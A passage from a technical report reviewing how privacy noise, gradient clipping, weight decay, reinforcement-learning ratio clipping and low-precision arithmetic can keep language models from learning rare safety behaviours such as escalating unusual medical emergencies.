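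The two results may be compatible, because storing five facts about each of 320,000 people takes far more capacity than learning a single triggered habit. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, since Gu and colleagues saw a similar threshold for one simple skill, calculating the slope of a line. For a safety behaviour in a large model, the number of examples is probably a better guide than their share of the training data, though it would be unwise to ignore share in a very small model.

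The effect of a given number of examples also depends on the surrounding data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same set of examples had little effect alone but a strong one once the training data included contrasting ordinary examples. The 1,900 textbook questions about chest pain that a developer leaves out when counting training examples may therefore still help, by showing the model what sets an emergency apart.

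### Effective count

A more useful number than the training count is the effective count, which adds the related examples that teach the same thing:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_{\text{own}} + \sum_j w_j\, n_j$$

Here $n_{\text{own}}$ is the number of training examples of the behaviour itself, $n_j$ is the number of examples of a related kind j, and $w_j$ is how much the model learns about the behaviour from one example of kind j, relative to one of the behaviour itself. Suppose a model has 100 examples of escalating heart attacks, 2,000 of escalating other medical emergencies with a weight of 0.5, and 5,000 of escalating suicidal crises with a weight of 0.1. The effective count is 100 + 1,000 + 500 = 1,600.

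Those weights are invented, and a developer would have to measure real ones. The most informative test is to repeat the safety training without any heart-attack examples and see how often the model still escalates heart attacks. If success falls from 95% to 90%, the model learns the behaviour mostly from other examples. If it falls to 30%, the model depends on those 100 examples, and a constraint that erases what it learned from them would do similar damage. This test is Feldman's memorisation score, applied to a group of examples instead of one. To measure the effective count, the developer can train more copies with no related examples and increasing numbers of heart-attack examples. If it takes 1,600 of them to reach 95%, the effective count is 1,600. Running these tests on a small stand-in model takes less compute but is risky, because Gu and colleagues found that small models can fail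 to learn things that larger ones learn easily from the same mixture.

Escalation has two parts, recognising the emergency and responding to it. The response, telling the user to call an ambulance now, is nearly the same in every emergency, so its effective count is probably high. The signs a model must recognise vary more between emergencies. Ordinary text often describes crushing chest pain, but much less of it would help a model spot early diabetic ketoacidosis in someone who mentions only thirst and a stomach ache. That knowledge is closer to the rare facts that did badly in Merullo and colleagues' experiment. A constrained model may therefore keep the habit of escalating but fail to notice when to use it. Memorised and borrowed parts can also work together, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues, so a single memorised symptom may be enough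 to trigger a borrowed response.

Escalation may have a shared core like the one for refusal, but this is still a guess. The closest evidence is that Joad and colleagues found the common core in all eleven kinds of refusal they studied, including refusals to give professional advice. But escalation differs from refusal because the chatbot has to go on helping. A chatbot that simply refused to discuss chest pain would fail the user.

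An outsider who can't retrain the model can still test it on emergencies it has certainly never seen. For example, the tester can invent a plant whose berries stop the heart within an hour, describe it in the prompt, and have a user report swallowing some. No training example covers this case, so a model that sends the user to emergency help must be relying on something more general. If it does so for the berries but not for the stomach ache, it has learned how to respond to an emergency but doesn't recognise that the stomach ache is one.

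## Training with privacy noise and per-example clipping

Developers sometimes train on data they have to protect, such as medical records or customers' messages. A model can memorise parts of this data and later repeat them to strangers. DP-SGD guards against this by limiting how much the model can learn from any one example. But the same limit can keep the model from learning unusual cases that appear only once.

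### How DP-SGD works

Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a random batch B of training examples.
2. Calculate the gradient of each example separately.
3. Shorten every gradient longer than C to length C.
4. Add up the results, then add a random number to each entry of the sum. The random numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σC.
5. Divide by the size of the batch and move the weights in the opposite direction.

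As a formula,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\left(\sum_{x \in B} g(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g(x)\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

where ‖g(x)‖ is the length of an example's gradient and the last term is the noise. Clipping comes first because it limits what the noise has to hide. No example can change the sum by more than C, so noise of about that size makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch.

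The privacy budget ε puts a number on this. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example, and let Z be any set of models that training might produce. The guarantee is that

$$\Pr[M(D) \in Z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in Z] + \delta,$$

where M(D) is the model that results from training on D, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often around one in a million. At ε = 0.1, one example can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which sounds like no protection at all. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give a more concrete interpretation. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of several equally likely people was in the training data. At ε = 8, the attacker can't succeed more than half the time unless they have narrowed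 the choice to fewer than 18 people. Typical budgets in practice lie between 1 and 10.

Developers set ε indirectly, through the noise multiplier σ, the batch size |B|, the number of steps T and the number of training examples N. As a rule of thumb, ε is proportional to |B|√T/(σN), so more noise or a larger training set lowers it.

### One batch of handwritten digits

The digit experiments in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* are small enough to work through by hand. The researchers used batches of 256 images, C = 1 and σ = 0.8, and trained for 60 passes through the data, which gave ε = 6.23. With 500 images of the 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit, 54,649 in all, the number of 8s in an average batch was

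$$256 \times \frac{500}{54{,}649} \approx 2.3,$$

compared with about 28 of each common digit.

After clipping, each image contributes a gradient of length at most 1. Even if all the 8s pull the weights in the same direction, their combined pull is at most 2.3, while a common digit's can reach 28. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.8 in both cases, so the pull of the 8s is at most about 3 times the noise, and a common digit's is at most 35 times. Real images of an 8 don't all pull the same way, so the actual ratio is lower.

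With neither clipping nor noise, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, the common digit used for comparison. Clipping alone or noise alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%. With both, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s fell only to 98%. The 8s lost more whether measured by the drop in accuracy (20 points against 1), the share of accuracy kept (79% against 99%) or the growth in errors (nearly eightfold against twofold).

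Noise and clipping each caused a 4-point drop alone but a 20-point drop together. The researchers conjecture that this happened because the model can still learn the rare digit under either constraint alone. With only noise, the gradients for the 8s had lengths over 20, large enough to outweigh the noise. With only clipping, the shortened gradients could still add up in parts of the model that other digits didn't use. With both, the average gradient for the 8s started at about 170 and was still 110 after 60 passes, so the model was far from having learned the digit. But clipping cut each of those gradients to 1, and noise of nearly the same size then obscured much of what remained. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but increased ε.

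The same paper found similar losses for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and rarer kinds of wildlife. The wildlife test had eight classes, ranging from 20,574 photographs of birds to 1,119 of ray-finned fishes. At ε = 4.67, the private model nearly matched the non-private model on the large classes but did much worse on the small ones. Reptiles were an exception. Both models recognised them well despite relatively few training photographs, so having few examples doesn't always reduce accuracy.

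In one test, the researchers trained models to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users. For the private model, they applied clipping and noise to each user's contribution instead of each example's. The private and non-private models both predicted about 18% of words correctly, but the private one used a smaller vocabulary and favoured very popular words. This hardly affected accuracy because popular words account for most correct predictions.

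### Why rare cases tend to lose more

Clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and examples that a model handles badly tend to have long gradients. Early in unconstrained training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping could harm a common but difficult class in the same way. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) discusses earlier work which concluded that the length of a group's gradients matters more than the size of the group.

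Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping does harm mainly by changing the direction of the training step. Suppose a batch has nine common examples whose gradients are 1 long and point east, and one rare example whose gradient is 20 long and points north. Their sum points 66 degrees north of east. After clipping with C = 1, the sum points only 6 degrees north of east, so the rare example has little effect on the step. Raising the learning rate can make up for short steps but can't correct their direction. The error also has the same bias from step to step, whereas random noise tends to cancel out.

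To separate clipping's effect on the length of training steps from its effect on their direction, the researchers trained digit classifiers without noise in two ways. Training with steps of the clipped length in the original direction produced a classifier that recognised 93.5% of examples of the rare digit and 99.0% of examples of a common digit. With steps of the original length in the clipped direction, the figures were 84.1% and 96.8%.

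Their remedy is to shrink all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the sum. The factor is C/Z, where Z is meant to exceed every gradient's length. The algorithm clips any gradient longer than Z to length C, and adjusts Z during training using a noisy count of the longest gradients. At the same ε of 5.9, this raised accuracy on the rare digit from 26.3% to 65.5%, compared with 84.3% without privacy. Accuracy on the common digit also rose, from 89.0% to 92.0%. The method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to a rare group, which is useful when the developer's list of rare behaviours is incomplete. However, a large Z makes every gradient small, which can slow learning.

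With plain DP-SGD, the network recognised 26.3% of the 8s here and 77% in the 2019 experiment, although both experiments used the same C and σ, 60 passes over the data and about the same share of 8s. The networks differed, and even without privacy one recognised 84.3% of the 8s and the other 97%. It would be unwise to apply any of these percentages to a chatbot.

### Is some loss unavoidable?

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) argue in *How unfair is private learning?* that a better algorithm can't remove the problem completely. They start from the fact that ε limits the effect of one example. If a kind of case appears k times in the training data, changing all k of its labels can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, ignoring δ. This factor is less than 2 when k is below (ln 2)/ε.

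Suppose the right answer for this kind of case is equally likely to be yes or no, and nothing else in the data indicates which. The trained model can be at most twice as likely to answer yes when its examples teach yes as when they teach no, and the same limit applies to answering no, so the model is right at most two-thirds of the time. The researchers' bound, which allows for δ, is an error rate of at least one-sixth.

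They illustrate this with a simple private algorithm that randomly flips some training labels and then takes a majority vote for each kind of case. For ε = 0.1, it must flip each label with 47.5% probability. The vote is then wrong about 45% of the time for a kind of case with five examples, but almost never for one with 6,000.

Their main theorem concerns algorithms with ε below 1.11 that make no mistakes on any kind of case that appears more than once. For some long-tailed distributions, such an algorithm is wrong on at most 2.5% of cases overall, but its error rate on the rare kinds is at least 50 percentage points higher than its overall error rate.

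This result covers only very rare kinds of case. At ε = 0.1, the bound on individual kinds applies to those that appear fewer than six times. At ε = 8, the threshold is below one example, so the bound rules nothing out. If δ is one in a million, the bound doesn't apply to kinds that appear more than about 13 times, however small ε is. The more general version of the theorem also assumes that the label of one kind of case reveals nothing about any other, and Feldman's argument about memorisation makes a similar assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that can generalise from training on strokes and overdoses to handling a heart attack.

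Sanyal and colleagues' own experiments also show that group size isn't the only factor that affects the accuracy gap. They divided photographs of celebrities into small groups in two ways, each time using 11 attributes such as hair colour. Group sizes were similar under both divisions, but private training opened a large accuracy gap under only one of them.

### Unusual examples in ordinary classes

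Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, offer a theory of why this might happen. They use "long-tailed" to describe atypical examples, which can belong to a large class. In their model, every input combines a clear signal that all members of its class share with a messier pattern that varies between examples but still carries some information about the class. A network can classify an input by its signal or, if the signal is weak, by having memorised similar patterns.

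The theory gives an upper limit on the error for each route, and privacy noise typically raises the limit more for memorised patterns. In tests on artificial data with 100 examples in every class, private models were nearly perfect when the signal was strong but did badly when it was weak, even where a non-private model could succeed by memorising. Results on real images at ε = 8 were similar. Non-private models were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while private models were clearly worse on the atypical ones.

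The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It assumes a two-layer network with enough neurons to fit all the training data, trained on batches that each contain a fixed fraction of the dataset. It also compares only upper bounds on error, and a higher bound doesn't prove a higher error. The experiments are closer to practice, though they also used small networks.

If chatbots behave similarly, privacy noise would do little harm to escalation when a user reports crushing chest pain, which is a strong signal, but more harm when the user mentions only thirst and a stomach ache. The chatbot could fail to escalate the second case even if its training data included plenty of diabetic emergencies, because few of them involved only those symptoms.

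### Planted facts in a language model

Ramesh and colleagues made the most direct measurement of how many repetitions a private language model needs to learn a fact. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Five appeared once in each pass through the data, five appeared 3 times, and so on up to 60 times. The researchers counted a fact as learned when the model assigned the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

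The pretrained GPT-2 needed 60 repetitions per pass at ε = 30, and 60 was too few at ε = 13. At ε ≈ 1,311, which provides hardly any privacy, the paper gives the threshold as 30 repetitions in one place and 7 in another. Seven is more plausible, because the paper reports that the pretrained model learned from fewer repetitions than a GPT-2 trained from random weights, which needed 30. The randomly initialised model learned nothing at any stricter privacy budget.

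A developer shouldn't take "60 repetitions" as a general rule, since the training set had only 580 lines. A more portable measure is the ratio between a behaviour's total pull on the weights and the total noise over the whole of training. Suppose n examples teach the behaviour, and all of them pull in the same direction at the full clipped length. Over T steps, their pull adds up to TC|B|n/N. The noise partly cancels itself out, so in that direction it reaches only about σC√T. Dividing the first by the second gives

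$$R = \frac{n\,|B|\,\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}.$$

Applied to the two experiments, this gives:

| Behaviour | R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rare digit, 50 images | 33 | Not learned |
| Planted fact, 60 repetitions, ε = 13 | 110 | Not learned |
| Planted fact, 60 repetitions, ε = 30 | 154 | Learned |
| Rare digit, 500 images | 331 | Partly learned (77%, or 97% without privacy) |

The order is about right, though with four cases from two very different models this could be luck. The calculation is also a best case, since the gradients of real examples don't all point in the same direction, and they shrink as the model learns.

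The rule of thumb for ε contains the same terms as R, so for a given δ and moderate budgets, R is roughly proportional to n × ε. If the privacy budget is halved, a behaviour needs about twice as many examples. At a fixed ε, adding ordinary data reduces a rare behaviour's share of the training data but doesn't make the behaviour harder to learn, because a larger dataset needs less noise for the same guarantee.

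For a behaviour with 100 examples and ε = 8, scaling from these experiments gives an R of around 100, which is borderline. If examples of other emergencies move the weights in the same direction and bring the effective count to 1,600, R is 16 times larger and the behaviour looks fairly safe from erasure. A chatbot that can already explain what a heart attack is may also need a smaller change to its weights than GPT-2 needed to learn a made-up name.

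### Fine-tuning a model that already knows things

Ramesh and colleagues had GPT-J write encyclopaedia articles and measured what share of the claims the real Wikipedia article supported. On AI topics that were new to the model, the share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the stricter budget produced no measurable gain.

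The private models made up content about things they had failed to learn. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system, they described a video game with weapons and types of enemy. A chatbot that fails to learn escalation will presumably also answer the user fluently, with no sign that anything is wrong.

On articles from GPT-J's original training data, the scores were 30.4% without privacy, 29.5% at ε = 16 and 30.6% at ε = 8, compared with 29.7% before fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that privacy noise preserves what a model already knows, but the set-up favoured this result. The researchers froze the model's original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, so the noise never altered the weights that held the old knowledge. Most of the fine-tuning articles were probably also in the original training data. A developer who privately retrains every weight may not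 get the same result.

The noise still had some effect on old material. The private models spread their probability over more possible next words, although they mostly kept the ranking of the likely ones. They also kept the facts, but perhaps with a smaller margin, which is the preferred response's lead over the next best one. A behaviour with a small margin could be easier to lose if the developer then compresses the model.

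### VaultGemma

Ramesh and colleagues gave the same article-writing test to three non-private models and to VaultGemma, which had privacy noise throughout its training at ε = 2. The table shows the percentage of supported claims.

| Topic of the articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
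| Recent science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

GPT-2 XL did as well on the science articles as VaultGemma, even though GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, before the articles were written, and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

None of the three is an exact counterpart to VaultGemma. Gemma 3 is about the same size but was trained on a different mixture of data, and Gemma 2 was trained on the same mixture but is twice as large. Privacy noise probably causes much of the gap, though how much is unclear. The results suggest that private training from scratch weakens factual knowledge in general. They don't show whether rare facts suffer more, because the test didn't sort facts by how often they appear in the training data.

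### When the gap doesn't widen

Berrada and colleagues found much less damage. They took an image classifier pre-trained on 14 million public photographs and fine-tuned it privately on chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given condition above a random one without it. On a set of 224,000 X-rays, the AUC was 89.2% at ε = 8 and 90.0% without privacy. On a set of 377,000, it was 79.5% at ε = 8 and 81.1% without privacy.

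The researchers then compared groups of patients by age, sex and race. Gaps between a group and the whole population weren't systematically wider in the private models. The difference between private and non-private training averaged about zero for groups of every size, but it varied more for small groups, so a particular small group may still have fared worse under private training.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the face and wildlife classifiers in the 2019 paper were pretrained too. But the later work used much more data, very large batches and carefully tuned noise, so private training lowered overall accuracy only a little. The wildlife test used batches of 32 and a single choice of settings, because one private run took about four days.

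The patient groups in the X-ray study also differed in kind from the rare class in the digit experiment. An enlarged heart presumably looks much the same on an X-ray in patients from large and small groups, so images from one group help the model with another. In the digit experiment, the rare class needed its own label, and the model could learn only a limited amount about an 8 from images of other digits. Rare safety behaviours probably fall somewhere in between, because different emergencies have different symptoms but call for the same response.

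The gap between groups also depends on the amount of noise, but more noise doesn't always widen it. In *Privacy at a Price*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models on income records, bank-marketing records and digits over a very wide range of noise levels, averaging hundreds of runs or more for each setting. As they added noise, the gap first widened and then narrowed, until the models were close to guessing and performed equally badly for every group. A theorem of Sanyal and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for extremely strict privacy budgets.

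Yang and colleagues also found that with a lower clipping threshold (C), the gap starts to widen at a smaller ε. On the income records, it started to widen at an ε of about 1 when C was 10, and at about 0.1 when C was 1. This seems to conflict with the finding that clipping turns the training step away from rare examples. But a lower threshold also reduces the noise, which is proportional to C in DP-SGD. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and the data.

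Most of these findings fit together if the accuracy gap between common and rare cases first widens and then narrows as noise increases. With little effective noise, which is roughly where the X-ray models were, no group loses much accuracy. With extreme noise, the model learns neither common nor rare cases. In between, it still has enough signal to learn the common cases but too little for the rare ones, as with the 500 images of an 8. The noise level at which the gap is widest depends on how many examples a behaviour has, how much it shares with other behaviours, and how large its gradients are. The same noise can therefore affect behaviours in one model differently, so a small drop in the average score doesn't show that a rare behaviour has been preserved. A narrow gap is reassuring only if accuracy on the common cases has held up.

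### Refusals and escalation

None of these seven studies tested whether a privately trained chatbot still refuses hazardous requests or escalates emergencies. Ramesh and colleagues, whose work comes closest, say they did not study training models to express uncertainty or refuse. Any prediction about safety behaviours therefore relies on evidence from models trained on digits, photographs, X-rays and facts.

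On that evidence, the order of training matters most. If a chatbot has already learned to escalate and the developer then fine-tunes it privately on customers' messages, the noise will probably do little harm, particularly if the original weights stay frozen. The new training data could still weaken the behaviour, as ordinary text slowly weakened the planted behaviour in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To check whether the data or the privacy method caused a loss, the developer can fine-tune a second copy on the same messages without clipping or noise.

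The risk is greater if the model has to learn the behaviour during private training. A general habit of refusing harmful requests has thousands of examples, so the model should still learn it at the usual privacy budgets. The model is most likely to miss behaviours that have perhaps a hundred examples or fewer and little in common with the rest of the training data, such as recognising an emergency from unusual symptoms. A developer can test for this by training pairs of models, one private and one not, with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples of the behaviour. If the non-private model learns the behaviour from 30 examples and the private one needs 1,000, the noise will stop the model from learning a behaviour that has only 100.

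## Ordinary clipping, weight decay and clipped reinforcement learning

Few language models are trained with privacy noise, but most are trained under other constraints that could affect rare behaviours. Developers routinely clip gradients, shrink weights and limit how far each update can change a model's outputs, mainly to keep training stable. These constraints are milder than DP-SGD and are easier to overlook because developers tend to treat them as ordinary settings.

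### Clipping the whole batch

Ordinary clipping limits the length of the batch's average gradient g to C, instead of limiting each example's gradient:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

*Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* proves that, for some kinds of loss, training with clipping converges arbitrarily faster than training with a fixed step size.

Ordinary clipping shrinks every example's contribution to the batch by the same factor, so the step keeps its direction. In the earlier batch, nine common examples pulled east with length 1 and one rare example pulled north with length 20. Per-example clipping turned the step from 66 degrees north of east to 6 degrees, whereas ordinary clipping with C = 1 keeps it at 66 degrees and shortens it from 2.19 to 1.

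Ordinary clipping can still put the rare example at a disadvantage, because it shortens the steps in which that example has the most influence. Suppose the example appears in one batch out of a hundred. The other 99 batches contain only common examples and each have an average gradient of length 1, so clipping doesn't change them. Over all hundred batches, clipping reduces the rare example's northward pull by 54%, from 2 to 0.91, but reduces the common examples' eastward pull by only 0.5%.

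In large batches this effect mostly disappears. If 999 common examples share a batch with the rare one, the average gradient has a length just under 1, so clipping does not change it. Large language models train on very large batches, so ordinary clipping is unlikely to stop one from learning to escalate.

### Clipping as a robust loss

According to *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022), Menon, Rawat and colleagues found in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020) that ordinary clipping alone doesn't make a network robust to wrong labels, even though it limits how much any one example can change the weights. They also proposed a variant that does make networks robust to wrong labels.

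The variant changes the loss itself. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label in the training data. The usual loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to p has size 1/p. The variant caps that slope at a number τ. The example's pull on the model's raw score for the label is then

$$\min\!\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \tau\right) \times p(1-p).$$

Without the cap, the pull is 1 − p, so the examples that the model gets most wrong pull hardest. With τ = 10, an example at p = 0.5 pulls as hard as before, but the pull of an example at p = 0.001 drops from 0.999 to 0.01. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains that the method is meant to do this, because examples with such low probabilities are likely to be mislabelled.

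They could also be the first correct examples of a rare behaviour. If a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the right reply about an unusual heart attack, the robust loss treats that reply like a labelling mistake. Feldman described this problem: a learner can't tell from a single example whether it is useful or an outlier. The research on robust losses covers classifiers, not chatbots, but the formula would discount a hard example the same way in both. A developer who uses such a loss to cope with messy safety data should therefore check what happens to the rare cases.

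### Optimizers and infrequent tokens

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of one, at a time. Most tokens in its vocabulary are rare. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, affects how quickly the model learns these rare tokens. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, moves each weight in proportion to its gradient.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. The model made little or no progress on the rarest tokens when trained with gradient descent, but improved on every group when trained with Adam, a standard optimizer for language models.

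They explain the difference with a deliberately simple case, in which each class of token has its own weight and makes up a share π of the data. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the fraction of the original error that remains is

$$(1 - \eta\pi)^t.$$

With η = 1, the error on a class that makes up 10% of the data halves in about 7 steps, but the error on a class that makes up 0.01% takes about 6,900. Raising η to 10 cuts this to about 690, but raising it much further makes training unstable for the common class. Adam avoids most of the problem by dividing each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A rare class has small gradients, so Adam divides by a small number and the steps are about as large as those for a common class.

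Rescaling the whole gradient, which resembles ordinary clipping, also helped in these experiments, but it did less to close the gap between common and rare classes. The researchers don't claim that rare classes are the only reason Adam works better.

Privacy noise can remove this advantage. In the Adam version of DP-SGD, the running estimate includes the noise, which is about equally large for every weight. If the noise is much larger than the gradients, Adam divides the steps for common and rare classes by nearly the same number. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) tests a correction that subtracts the known amount of noise from the estimate. The table shows training accuracy for a simple model on artificial data, with C = 1 and σ = 10.

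| Private optimizer | Class with 1,024 examples | Classes with 128 examples | Classes with 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100% | 0% | about 0.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 92.3% | 41% | about 2.5% |
| Adam | 93.0% | 36% | about 1.5% |
| Adam with the correction | 87.5% | 47% | 9.5% |

The correction improved results on the rare classes and made them somewhat worse on the most common one, but the model still learned few of the rarest examples. The differences between optimizers were smaller when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, and all four did about equally badly on the rarest tokens.

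These results are only an analogy for safety behaviours. A rare token has some weights in the model's last layer that are almost its own, so Adam can give those weights larger steps. A chatbot escalates by using common words, such as "call" and "now", in a rare situation. This behaviour probably relies mostly on weights that many other behaviours also use. If so, Adam's estimate of gradient size for those weights will reflect the common examples, and the rare behaviour will get little or no boost.

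### Weight decay and infrequent tokens

Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. This keeps the weights small, which makes training more stable. But a weight that only rare examples push up will shrink in the long gaps between those examples.

In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) measured how much weight decay worsens a model's predictions of rare tokens. They trained four models, with 270 million to 3 billion weights, on 25,000 film reviews and on a larger set of 75,000, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They compared the ordinary average loss with a balanced loss that counts every distinct token equally, however often it appears.

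| Weight decay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Balanced loss | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |

At the strongest weight decay shown, the average loss was a third higher than with no weight decay, while the balanced loss was about 2.5 times as high. At a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting for large models, the increases were 2% and 6%. In a simplified model, a token that appears too few times isn't learned at all, and doubling the weight decay quadruples the number of appearances it needs.

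The loss figures overstate the damage. Accuracy per token fell only from 98.80% to 98.71% between the weakest and strongest weight decay, so the models still nearly always predicted the right token, but with less confidence. All these figures come from text the models had trained on, about 26 times over for the smaller dataset. It is unclear how much weight decay would harm the prediction of rare tokens in a far larger model that sees most of its text once.

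A chatbot that has memorised how to handle an unusual emergency could be vulnerable in a similar way if the memory depends on weights that few other examples use. But the danger seems small during later fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand steps would shrink an otherwise unused weight by only 0.1%.

### Ratio clipping in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a scoring system gives each a reward. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average responses more likely and those in worse ones less likely. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often use the same batch for several updates. By the later updates, the model has changed and might no longer write those responses.

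Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, limits how far the model can drift before it generates new ones. For each token, the software computes the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{probability under the current model}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote the response}}.$$

The token contributes nothing to the update if the response was better than average and r is above 1 + ε, or if the response was worse than average and r is below 1 − ε. The usual value of ε is 0.2. GRPO, a popular method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, uses the same clip.

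A limit on the ratio is much stricter for unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before it is clipped. The upper limit never affects a token with a probability of 0.9, because that token would have to reach an impossible probability of 1.08. Each new batch of responses resets the ratio, but a token that gains 20% per batch still needs 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5.

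Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They noticed that the model's responses to a prompt were becoming nearly identical, and suspected that the clip was keeping unlikely but useful tokens from becoming more likely. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. They raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The responses became more varied, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 36% to 38%. During training, the model also began to check and reconsider earlier steps, which it had almost never done at first, but the researchers don't attribute this to the clip.

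*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax, makes that connection. The company found that words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a change of course in the model's reasoning, were rare and had low probabilities. After the first update on a batch, their ratios tended to be so high that the clip removed these words from the remaining updates. MiniMax used each batch for 16 rounds of updates and found that raising the upper limit helped less in this setup.

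Their own method, CISPO, keeps every token in the update. Tokens with higher ratios normally get more weight, and CISPO caps that weight instead of discarding the token. In a test on mathematics problems, it matched DAPO's performance in half as many training steps. Xu (2025) notes that the later MiniMax-M2 and a large-scale training recipe from Meta also use it.

### Do the clipped words matter?

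Later work supports the observation that clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens, but suggests that "wait" is a less clear example than it first appeared. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the 50 tokens that clipping most often blocked in rewarded responses. They include "wait", but also "the", "1" and "Let". Not every "wait" changes the model's reasoning, either. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes those that come before the model becomes confident in its answer from those that come afterwards, when it is usually just checking or restating the result.

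Qi and colleagues also removed the clip for tokens with probabilities below 0.1, and a model with 1.7 billion weights learned noticeably faster. Removing only the upper limit, the one that affects "wait" in a good response, did not speed up learning significantly. Removing only the lower limit helped at first, but performance later fell as the responses lost variety. Removing both worked best. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the upper limit reduces the variety of a model's outputs and the lower limit increases it.

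Developers probably shouldn't stop clipping, since some of the CISPO runs in the 2026 experiments collapsed. Qi and colleagues instead propose limiting the change in a token's probability. With a limit of 0.15, a token at 0.01 could rise to 0.16, and one at 0.99 could fall only to 0.84. Ordinary ratio clipping would let the second token fall to 0.79. The new method was faster and more stable than GRPO and CISPO in their main tests.

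*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that unlikely tokens have too much influence because they produce larger gradients, which can outweigh those of likely tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reconciles the two views by looking at the number of updates per batch. With few updates, such as 2, the model has barely changed, so the clip seldom acts and unlikely tokens dominate. With 16, the ratios of unlikely tokens spread out so much that the clip removes many of these tokens, and likely tokens dominate instead. A developer who wants to know whether ratio clipping is holding back rare responses should therefore check the number of updates per batch as well as ε.

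### Low-precision training

Developers can also speed up training by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. They usually keep a more precise copy of the weights so that small updates can add up, whereas rounding a finished model can erase them.

In reinforcement learning, imprecise arithmetic can trigger the ratio clip by mistake. Often one program generates the responses and another calculates the gradients, and the two may give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Suppose the first gives a token a probability of 0.002 and the second gives it 0.003. The ratio is already 1.5 before any update, so the clip discards the token if the response was good. For a token with a probability near 0.9, the same gap of 0.001 changes the ratio by only about 0.1%. Qi and colleagues found that the ratios in a model with 30 billion weights were very erratic for unlikely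 tokens, even though both programs used identical weights.

The MiniMax developers had a similar mismatch, which stopped the reward from rising. They fixed it by using 32-bit numbers in the model's output layer, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

Rounding errors might also help a model explore by making some unlikely responses slightly more likely, so that training has a chance to reward them. This would help with escalation only if the scoring system rewarded the right response when it appeared.

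### Escalation under reinforcement learning

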